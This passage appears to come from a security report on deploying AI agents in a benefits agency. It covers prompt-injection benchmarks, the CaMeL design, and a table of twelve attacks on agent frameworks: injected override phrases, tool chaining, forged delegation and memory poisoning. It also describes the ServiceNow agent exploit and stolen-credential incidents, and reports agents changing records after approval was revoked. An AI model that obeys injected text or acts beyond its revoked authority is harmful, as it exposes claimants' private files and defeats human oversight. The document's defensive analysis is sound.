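| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
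| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attack patterns. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had come to do too well for the scores to be informative.

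How well an agent resists attack depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but with a graphical interface it failed in most cases when the attacker could keep trying. None of the tests reproduced a benefits agency's mailroom, so the agency would have to test its own agent. It should also allow for repeated attempts, since a sender whose first letter fails can freely write another.

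The 0% for browser agents is impressive but not a guarantee. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result at the 95% confidence level. The Decoder also specifies that Opus 5 is nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which may include safeguards that an agency's LangGraph application lacks. Such safeguards can matter a great deal. A later comparison by VentureBeat put the success rate of hijackings against Opus 4.8's browser agent at 31% before safeguards took effect. The same comparison found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose different tests in different documents, so a buyer can't rank their models on published figures.

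Real attackers also adapt to defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks tailored to 12 published defences, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations of most of those defences, attack success rates had been near zero.

Attackers who can revise their attempts still occasionally succeed against strong models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and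 use it against another.

Automated attackers have had mixed results. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train one model to attack another by rewarding successful injections. Both fail completely against leading models because they never find a first success and so have no reward to learn from. OpenAI reports better results with GPT-Red, an internal model trained through self-play. A publicly known attack tool's failure against a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe from a well-resourced attacker.

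### The comparison with SQL injection

A 2% success rate for attacks would be alarming in a database, because database programmers have a remedy that works every time. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form field, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

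David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that models have no such remedy. The centre is one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance. He writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", and that filters, training and data markings try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. Security teams that treat it as another form of SQL injection may buy a product marketed as a fix and leave the agent's privileges unchanged.

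The label is common even at Microsoft. Its advisory called EchoLeak "AI command injection", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

The 2026 measurements support his main point. Attack success rates have fallen quickly since he wrote, and they may already be low enough for an agent that can do little harm. But these rates come from trying attacks, so they can't guarantee that the next attack will fail, whereas a correctly used parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the attacker types. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

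His argument applies to the model, but an agency deploys a model inside an orchestration layer. That layer can set the commands first and let the untrusted text supply only values, as a parameterised query does. David C also recommends such safeguards, which do not depend on a model's judgement, and cites research from Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on them.

### Designs that separate reading from acting

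That research is *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), in which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a system called CaMeL. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed and the order in which they run.
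2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content. It has no tools and can only fill in values that the program asks for, such as a date or a case number.
3. The interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and before each tool call it checks these records against security rules that people have written.

If the caseworker asked this system to answer a letter about a stopped payment, the program would fetch the letter, extract the case number, look up the payment and draft a reply. The letter's paragraph about a linked case could not add a second search, because the program would be complete before any model read the letter.

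The husband could still try to make the quarantined model return his wife's case number instead of his own. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program requires a case number and receives one. The interpreter needs a rule that allows a search using a case number from an email only if the agency's records link that number to the verified sender. Without such a rule, an agency using CaMeL would still be vulnerable to this attack.

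Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The security guarantee covers the attacks that the rules describe, but a letter can still cause the quarantined model to give the caseworker a misleading summary.

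The loss could be larger in the mailroom. "Deal with the morning's mail" is hard to turn into a program because the right steps depend on each letter's contents. The agency could have the quarantined model sort letters into a fixed list of types, each with a plan written by staff, and send anything unusual to a person. A malicious letter might then trigger the wrong plan, but it couldn't create a new one. The agent would be less flexible, which removes part of the reason for using one.

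David C relays a simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. With the husband's letter in its input, the agent could open only what he could open himself, so the tool-execution code would block the search for his wife's file. This requires reliable permission checks but no second model or generated program. The rule is stricter than it sounds, because an agent that has read a stranger's letter may not use staff privileges while that letter, or anything derived from it, remains in its input or memory.

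Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found the same kind of trade-off throughout the field. No single strategy did well on robustness, coverage, overhead and scalability at once, and stronger protection consistently required more time and tokens.

### What the agencies recommend and what researchers have studied

In their joint guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners write that strong input controls "can partially mitigate many common risks". The controls they recommend are validating and sanitising inputs, adding prompt injection filters and checking that the system has interpreted the user's intent correctly. Separately, they call for a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt. "Partially" is a fair description, because EchoLeak got past a filter of the kind they recommend.

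The six agencies also recommend designing systems with distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them and strict controls where one agent hands work to another. This is close to CaMeL's division of labour, but the agencies do not spell out the most important restriction, which is on what the Reader can pass to the Actuator. If the Actuator is also a language model and the Reader can send it free text, that text can include the malicious paragraph. An agency that follows this advice should limit the Reader's output to fixed fields and check each one before the Actuator uses it. The suggestion is also easy to overlook because it appears in a list about managing third-party components, while input filters have their own heading.

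Research offers agencies more evidence about attacks than about remedies. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Attack research outnumbered defence research by 3.9 to 1. Two thirds of the papers dealt with inputs to the model, including prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with the actions that follow, such as tool misuse and sandbox escapes.

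The ratio is a rough guide. One reviewer classified most of the papers, although a second checked 15 of them and largely agreed. The databases may also have missed work published since late 2024, the period in which CaMeL appeared. A count of papers also doesn't measure protection, since one good design can defend against many published attacks. The small number of papers on actions is the more worrying result for an agency, because the safeguards that don't rely on the model's judgement operate at the action stage. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that most defences intervene before the model runs and few monitor its output.

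## Permission checks between tools, files, memory and agents

When the husband's letter reached the correspondence agent, the orchestration layer checked that the agent was allowed to search case files and then ran the search. It didn't check whether the agent had any reason to open his former wife's file to answer a question about his payments.

### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

The tool registry lists the actions an agent can perform, but whether the agent is allowed to perform one depends on who asked, for which task and about whose record. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent needs separate authorization at each trust boundary, because permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to anyone.

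Most organisations already check the agent's credential at the system it is trying to use. For example, the file server checks it when the agent searches the case files. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), such a check establishes only what the credential allows, not whether the agent's current task calls for the action. The server can't tell whether the caseworker asked for the husband's file or his wife's, because it receives the same credential for both and doesn't receive the caseworker's request. The orchestration layer has that request, so it can compare it with the file the agent tries to open.

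The procurement agent in the joint guidance, the earlier example of a confused deputy, shows how organisations end up without this comparison. The organisation evaluated the agent's permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents came to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. Checking who had requested each payment, and under which contract, might have stopped the attacker's fraudulent payments.

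In another scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own write access covers them. The orchestration layer should have checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's.

### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

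Lazer and colleagues tested these boundaries in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. They ran twelve experiments, using gpt-4o-mini in all four frameworks. The attacker could submit instructions, plant text in documents or memory, supply files and impersonate an agent, but had no stolen credentials or administrator access. An attack counted as successful only if it had an unauthorized effect, such as opening a protected file, and not if the model merely proposed a forbidden command.

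| Experiment | What the attacker tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct prompt injection | A user's request tells the agent to read a secret file | Three simple versions failed everywhere; an audit framing triggered the file-reading tool in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw |
| 2. Indirect prompt injection | A retrieved document contains the same instructions | Same as experiment 1 |
| 3. Tool chaining | An agent that should only summarise a report reads a secret, encodes it and writes it to a file | The agent opened the secret file in all four |
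| 4. Shell commands | Injected text asks the agent to list and delete a directory | No damage in any framework |
| 5. Encoded instruction | A component without privileges decodes a hidden instruction and passes it to one that can create files | The second component created a file in all four, under a wrong name in LangChain |
| 6. File swap | A link leads to a different file after the layer has checked it | The agent opened the private file in all four |
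| 7. Path traversal | A list of attachments includes a path that leads out of the permitted folder | Blocked in all four |
| 8. Delegated command | A planner without privileges asks an executor to open a remote shell | The command reached the executor in all four, where a filter blocked it |
| 9. Session memory | The conversation history contains false claims | Agents repeated them in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses |
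| 10. Long-term memory | A searchable store contains false records | Agents repeated them in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses |
| 11. Forged delegation | A document claims administrative authority and orders an agent to read a secret | Succeeded in all four without an authorization check and in none with one |
| 12. Forged approval | A message claims that a trusted reviewer has approved an action | Succeeded in all four without verification and in none with it |

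The three simple injections were an order to ignore previous instructions, a separator that made the text look like a new task, and a fake system update. The version that worked presented reading the secret file as part of an audit and necessary for a complete summary. None of the agents that opened the file repeated the secret in their final answers, so a filter on those answers would have detected nothing. But the secret had entered the model's input, and a later tool call could have sent it elsewhere. AutoGen's agent never opened the file, but Lazer and colleagues could not determine how much the framework and the model each contributed to such results.

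Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. They point out that an action's relevance to the task does not authorize it. An attacker who makes a secret file look relevant may get past a relevance check.

In two of the experiments, ordinary code prevented harm. In the shell experiment, LangChain's agent accepted the malicious commands, but a configured approval step interrupted them before they reached the machine. The other three agents did not attempt them. In the path experiment, three of the applications worked out where each path really led and rejected any outside the permitted folder, while OpenClaw relied on a sandbox.

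The study used a small model from 2024, and newer models resist injected instructions much better, so the first three experiments probably overstate the success rates an attacker could expect today. The file swap depends far less on the model, because it exploits the code that runs after the model makes its request. Lazer and colleagues also wrote many of the protections themselves, so an agency that installs LangGraph does not get the authorization check from experiment 11. The study did not comprehensively test the identity systems and policy engines that large organisations already run, so an agency can't infer from it whether its own would have stopped these attacks.

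### Permissions that outlast their reasons

In the file-swap experiment, the agent had to read a report through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The layer confirmed that the link led to a harmless file in the permitted folder. The experimenters then redirected the link to a private file elsewhere, and the layer opened that file without checking again. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

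The interval between check and use can be much longer. In the joint guidance's support-ticket scenario, an organisation uses an agent to sort customers' tickets and retrieve account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on cached authorization decisions and can still call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

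*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about similar flaws in real products, since fixed, including OpenClaw and the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, circumstances changed after the approval. For instance, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if somebody had since rewritten it.

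Santos-Grueiro also tested whether newer models notice such changes. Each of 18 tasks ended in a change to a record, which the agent's instructions allowed only if the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table shows how often the agent made the change anyway when there was no external check to block it.

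| Model | No signal | Notice sent to the agent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests. The three strongest models almost always stopped if a notice reached them in time. Without a notice, they usually went ahead, and only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check whether the approval was still valid. In some of these cases, no available tool could have revealed the change.

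Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval in the same step that makes the change permanent. In one test with LangChain's standard approval feature, 28 changes went through although their authority was no longer valid. In matching runs with the added check, all 28 were blocked. A complete protected operation typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, so speed is hardly a reason to leave the check out. However, the check protects only the changes that pass through it, and only when the facts that have shifted since approval are listed in the organisation's policy.

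One of the main recommendations in the six agencies' joint guidance is a centralised policy decision point that verifies identity and authorization for each request. This service applies the organisation's rules to a description of the request, then approves or denies it. It would have prevented the problem with the support-ticket agent's cached permissions. But an approval can also become outdated in the moment before the tool acts. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, software that rechecked an approval just before writing a change still let the change through if the owner withdrew approval after the recheck. For changes to an address or bank account, the case database itself should therefore confirm the approval as it saves the new value.

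The usual way of judging a pilot project could miss changes that an agent makes without valid approval. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. All five models made at least one change after the approval had been revoked, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every such change full credit because it checks only the final state of the database. A benefits agency that counted only correctly updated records would also miss unauthorized changes.

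### Requests passed from one agent to another

The correspondence agent cannot write to the case database, but it can ask the records agent to do so. The forged-delegation experiment used a similar arrangement. An attacker placed an instruction in a project summary that named a target file, gave a justification and claimed administrative authority. The first agent copied these details into a structured request. The second agent, which could read files, opened the secret file and included its contents in the report.

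In the protected version, code checked whether the first agent had the authority to delegate this action. The agent lacked that authority, so the code removed the action and the file path from the request, and the second agent never received what it needed to carry out the action. The protected version of the forged-approval experiment replaced the attacker's unsupported claim of approval with a record listing the approved action, the output file and the request number. A coordinator compared these fields with the request before anything ran. Keys and certificates can prove which agent sent a message, but the receiving system must still check whether that agent is allowed to request the action.

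Experiments 5 and 8 are relevant to the advice to separate orchestrator, reader and actuator roles. In both, the component that read the attacker's text had no dangerous privileges, but its output still led a more powerful component to act. The filter that stopped the remote shell detected one well-known attack pattern. It would not have detected a false change of address, which looks like a genuine one.

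Aaron Costello, then of the security company AppOmni, found the same weakness in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial product in which agents can discover each other and share work. He created a user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's. This user's ticket contained an instruction to copy the text of a restricted ticket into it, and to find other agents if the first one could not do this alone. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent called a record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

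ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the attack, which worked because the agents ran with the administrator's privileges rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. The agent could not have opened the restricted ticket under the rule David C relayed, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role.

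ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". By default, the product grouped agents on the same channel into one team and made them discoverable. An administrator who kept the defaults would therefore have the risky arrangement, and no patch would change it. Costello advises supervised execution for tools that alter records or send email, and separate teams for agents with different duties. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but the measures he recommends use ServiceNow's own settings. He describes his own tests, which are not evidence that criminals have used the method.

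Researchers have proposed tighter rules for delegating authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), access to sensitive systems lasts only as long as the task, and privileges narrow as one agent passes work to the next. A separate rule can limit which permissions an agent may pass on. The joint guidance would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

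In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) built and measured a system of this kind. It passes limits on scope and spending down the chain and can only tighten them. It also compares each request with what the agent has already done in the session, so it can refuse forbidden combinations of individually permitted steps, such as the tool-chaining attack. On an idle machine, 99% of decisions took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. The system had a larger effect on agents' task performance, which fell on the AgentDojo benchmark by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

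Expiry also has to apply to work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If a caseworker cancels an address change, the agency also has to cancel the records agent's pending request.

### False information in memory

Lazer and colleagues ran memory experiments that did not involve forbidden tools. In the first, they inserted false claims into the conversation history, presented as recaps, handover notes, emergency messages or reports on past incidents. The agents repeated the claims in 66.9% of responses with OpenClaw, 78.0% with LangChain, 92.6% with LangGraph and 92.8% with AutoGen. None of the agents made these claims when they had not been inserted. OpenClaw's lower figure may not reflect better security, because it also answered only 61.3%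 of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 87.5% to 90.7% for the others.

The second experiment used a long-term memory store with 84 true and 72 false records. The search returned poisoned records in 82.3% of cases, and agents repeated the false claim in slightly under half of their responses. However, the agents answered only 24.1% to 33.3% of clean questions correctly, so the memory system performed poorly even without an attacker.

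*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, provides better evidence on lasting effects. The researchers added a malicious instruction to one tool result in one session, let the memory system store whatever it normally would, and checked whether the attack succeeded in later sessions without further action by the attacker. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it succeeded in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After an automated process tailored the instruction's wording to each memory system, these rates rose to between 30.1% and 71.0%.

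Poisoned memories also multiplied. An agent that acted on the planted instruction could record its action as a new memory, which then looked like established practice. Deleting the original entry would not remove these later memories.

Companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) described website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that give the visitor's assistant hidden instructions to remember. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts told the assistant to treat a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. These companies were promoting themselves, but the same method could plant a false office procedure in an assistant's memory.

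A natural defence is to label each memory with its source. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared agents with no source labels, agents with labels the model could see, and agents with visible labels that the surrounding software also enforced. The test ran for 60 sessions in a simulated back office that paid invoices and sent reports. Each model faced 150 planted items, and the table gives the share that later caused a wrong action.

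| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With enforcement on, the software never let an untrusted memory start an action and never merged one with something the user had said. If a payment depended on an untrusted account number, the software showed the user the number and its source and asked for confirmation. The only attacks that still succeeded against Llama were those approved by a simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten.

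Visible labels were enough for four of the models, but an agency can't be sure that its own model will follow them, and an update may change how it behaves. The joint guidance advises that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions". On its own, this advice leaves the decision to the model, as visible labels do. Ranking memories by trustworthiness is also too weak. In the tests reported in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a search that favoured trusted sources did no better than one without a defence, within statistical error.

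When nobody was attacking, enforcement in Motwani's simulation lowered the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The user had to confirm each genuine fact from outside, such as a supplier's new account number, once before the agent could rely on it. The number of confirmations therefore grows with the number of outside facts, not with the number of requests. A benefits agency gets new facts in most of its post, so its staff would probably face more confirmations than the simulated user did.

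The labels also made cleanup possible. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents, most of the planted memories that undefended agents had saved remained, because nothing linked them to their source. With labels, none remained. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories the cleanup also removed.

These attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, but a hurried caseworker might confirm a false address by checking the email that supplied it. Confirmation is useful only if it comes from a separate source, such as a call to the telephone number already on file.

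### Rules for the correspondence agent

The table pairs each control with the failure it addresses and gives a version for the benefits agency. The first five controls follow the joint guidance, and the last follows Lazer and colleagues' recommendation to keep untrusted memories distinguishable from verified facts.

| Failure | Control | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| The layer checks a permission once and reuses the answer | A central policy decision for each request | Every search, update and email goes to the decision service with the caseworker's name, the task and the case number |
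| An agent uses a legitimate tool for something outside its task | Permissions limited to the task | A payment query opens one claimant's file and payment history, and cannot change bank details |
| Text from a stranger reaches an agent that can act on it | Separate orchestrator, reader and actuator roles | The correspondence agent passes the records agent a case number, a type of change and a new value, but no free text |
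| Delegated authority survives the task | Expiry times and a recorded chain of grants | Permission to change one address ends when the caseworker closes the letter |
| An agent widens its own access | No self-granted privileges | No agent has a tool that edits roles or access rules |
| A stored claim becomes an accepted fact | Enforced source labels in memory | An address from an email stays unverified, and cannot trigger an update, until staff confirm it independently |

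With these rules, the husband's letter could still cause the model to request his wife's file, but the decision service would deny the request because her case number does not belong to the verified sender. If the agency's records still link the couple's cases from the time of their marriage, however, the service might allow the search. Before relying on such links, the agency would have to remove outdated ones and set a separate, stricter rule for protected addresses.

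The hardest control to write is the limit on an agent's permissions for each task. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. One answer is to have a model read the caseworker's request and draft the permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is circular if the model that needs permission also writes the policy, because a manipulated prompt can lead it to grant itself more. A caseworker could review each draft, but this would take further work and attention.

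Staff could instead approve a template in advance for each common kind of letter. This suits a benefits agency, where many letters ask for the same few things. It also gives auditors a fixed rule to examine. The department responsible for the case files could set the maximum access for every template, as in the design from *If Agents Were Angels*, and the team running the agent could only reduce it. Letters that fit no template would go to a caseworker.

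The agency would have to write its first templates without a finished federal example to follow. NIST (2026) plans security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems as the last volume in a series it intends to complete in 2027.

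## Agent identities and stored credentials

A decision service can refuse the husband's search only if it can identify the agent making the request and the person the agent is acting for. In many organisations, that identification depends on a key or token, and anyone who copies it can make the same requests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that identity is a "critical and underexamined" part of agent security and that current practice often violates basic principles.

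### How an agent proves who it is

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string of characters that the orchestration layer sends with every request. An access token is a similar string with limits attached. Under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for such tokens, an authorization server issues a token that permits specific operations at a specific service until it expires. The agent may also receive a refresh token for renewing it.

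Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that neither API keys nor bearer tokens prove who is calling.

A cryptographic identity lets an agent prove who it is. The agent holds a private key that it never sends, and a certificate ties the matching public key to the agent's name. To connect, the agent signs new data with the private key, and the service checks the signature using the public key in the certificate. Because the data is different for each connection, someone who records the exchange can't reuse it.

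ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. A copy of a static key in an old log file may still give access to a system months later. If several agents share a key, the receiving service can't distinguish between them, and staff can't cut off one without cutting off all of them. When one server stores all the keys, an attacker who breaks into it gets every key, as happened when attackers copied secrets from Langflow.

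The use of a stolen key is also hard to detect. Monitoring software flags departures from an agent's normal behaviour, but an intruder using the agent's own key may stay within that behaviour until the damage is done.

### Acting as the user or as the agent

Lending an agent a person's login is the quickest way to give it access. According to NIST, employees now commonly do this, and many run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent can then access everything the employee can, and other systems can't tell the two apart.

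An agency can give an agent its own account or a delegated token that names both the agent and the person it is working for. This choice can affect whether the agency can later determine who opened a particular benefits file.

| How the agent signs in | Entry in the case-file log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| With the caseworker's login | Caseworker 17 opened file 4471 | Whether she or the agent opened it |
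| With one account that serves all caseworkers | Correspondence agent opened file 4471 | Whose task it was working on |
| With a delegated token | Correspondence agent, for caseworker 17, opened file 4471 | Whether a letter had manipulated the agent |

The first entry could get an innocent caseworker disciplined, and it also lets a guilty one blame the agent. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that the person responsible for an action can't credibly deny it.

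Giving an agent its own account makes it visible but can create a confused deputy, like the update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider who had no right to access them. A delegated token lets the case-file system limit access to files that both the agent and the caseworker are allowed to see. Newer standards would make these limits more precise. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a detailed permission instead of a broad category, and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the limits from one agent to the next.

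Even a complete log entry does not show why the agent opened the file. To determine that, the agency also has to record which letter was in the model's input. NIST lists tracking prompts and data sources among the aims of its proposed project on agent identity.

### The LiteLLM gateway

A model gateway is designed to concentrate credentials. LiteLLM stores an organisation's keys for its model suppliers and issues its own "virtual keys" to applications. The benefits agency's correspondence agent would present a virtual key, and LiteLLM would attach the supplier's real key before forwarding the request.

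This design is sensible because the agent never handles the supplier's key, and staff can cancel one application's virtual key without disturbing the others. But anyone who can read the gateway's database gets all the credentials stored there.

NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes a 2026 SQL injection vulnerability in the code that checks virtual keys, affecting versions from 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7. The gateway looked up each key in its database without using a parameterised query, so an attacker without an account could inject commands by sending a specially written "key" to any of the gateway's model addresses.

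*LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, an alert from Uganda's computer emergency response team (CERT.UG), reports that an attacker could extract all virtual keys, the stored credentials for model suppliers and the gateway's environment variables. According to NVD, the attacker might also be able to change the database. The alert puts the first observed attacks 36 hours after public disclosure.

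CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on Friday, 8 May 2026, and gave federal agencies until Monday, 11 May, to comply. BOD 26-04, which tied deadlines to risk, came a month later. The catalog entry itself does not mention replacing keys, so an agency could upgrade on time while stolen credentials for its model suppliers still worked.

In June, CISA listed a second LiteLLM flaw, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported. The flaw is a command injection, which lets an attacker run operating system commands on the gateway's server. CISA listed another LiteLLM flaw in September.

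### The Salesloft Drift tokens

An agency can patch its own gateway, but a supplier may also hold credentials for the agency's systems. Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, runs an AI chat agent on its customers' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded content from its code repositories and explored its systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why it kept the tokens in that environment.

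The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers had genuine tokens, so they exploited no flaw in Salesforce. They exported large volumes of records and searched them for further credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

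One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which used Drift on its website. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce records at 22:14 UTC on 12 August, using the integration's stolen credential, and spent hours on 14 August studying how the support system worked and how many requests it would accept. On 17 August, the attacker returned from a different network address and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. The attacker then deleted the export job to hide it, but Cloudflare traced it through the remaining log entries.

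Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. It searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers who followed the notice would have had no particular reason to search their logs. Salesloft had also indicated that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

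After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing its integrations' secrets every week. This limits how long a stolen secret works if the theft goes undetected, but the attacker took only about four and a half days from first login to export. A weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a two in three chance of falling within that period, and even then it would have helped only if the attacker couldn't steal the new secret from the same supplier.

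Cloudflare also recommends accepting an integration's requests only from known network addresses and giving it only the access it needs. Either measure could have worked here before anyone detected the theft. An agency that connects a supplier's chat agent to its case system should at least keep a list of the tokens it has granted, so that staff can revoke them without waiting for the supplier.

### Remedies in the joint guidance

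The six agencies want developers to give every agent a "cryptographically anchored identity with its own unique keys or certificates". Their other recommendations build on this. At the benefits agency, a request to read a claimant's file could go as follows:

1. **Registration.** Staff enter the correspondence agent in a trusted registry, with its certificate and its authorised role. They regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running.
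2. **Mutual authentication.** When a caseworker opens a letter, the agent connects to the agency's token service. Both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys, a method called mutual TLS. An impostor can therefore pose neither as the agent nor as the service.
3. **Registry check.** The token service looks up the agent and refuses any agent or key that is not in the registry. A colleague's forgotten prototype would get nothing.
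4. **Just-in-time credential.** The service issues a token that covers this claimant's file and names the agent and the caseworker.
5. **Revocation.** When the caseworker closes the letter, the service cancels the token, even if it has time left.

The main list in the joint guidance recommends just-in-time credentials only for high-impact or privileged actions. An appendix on prerequisites goes further, advising organisations to replace static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The appendix's rule is better for a benefits agency, because even a routine search there opens somebody's private file.

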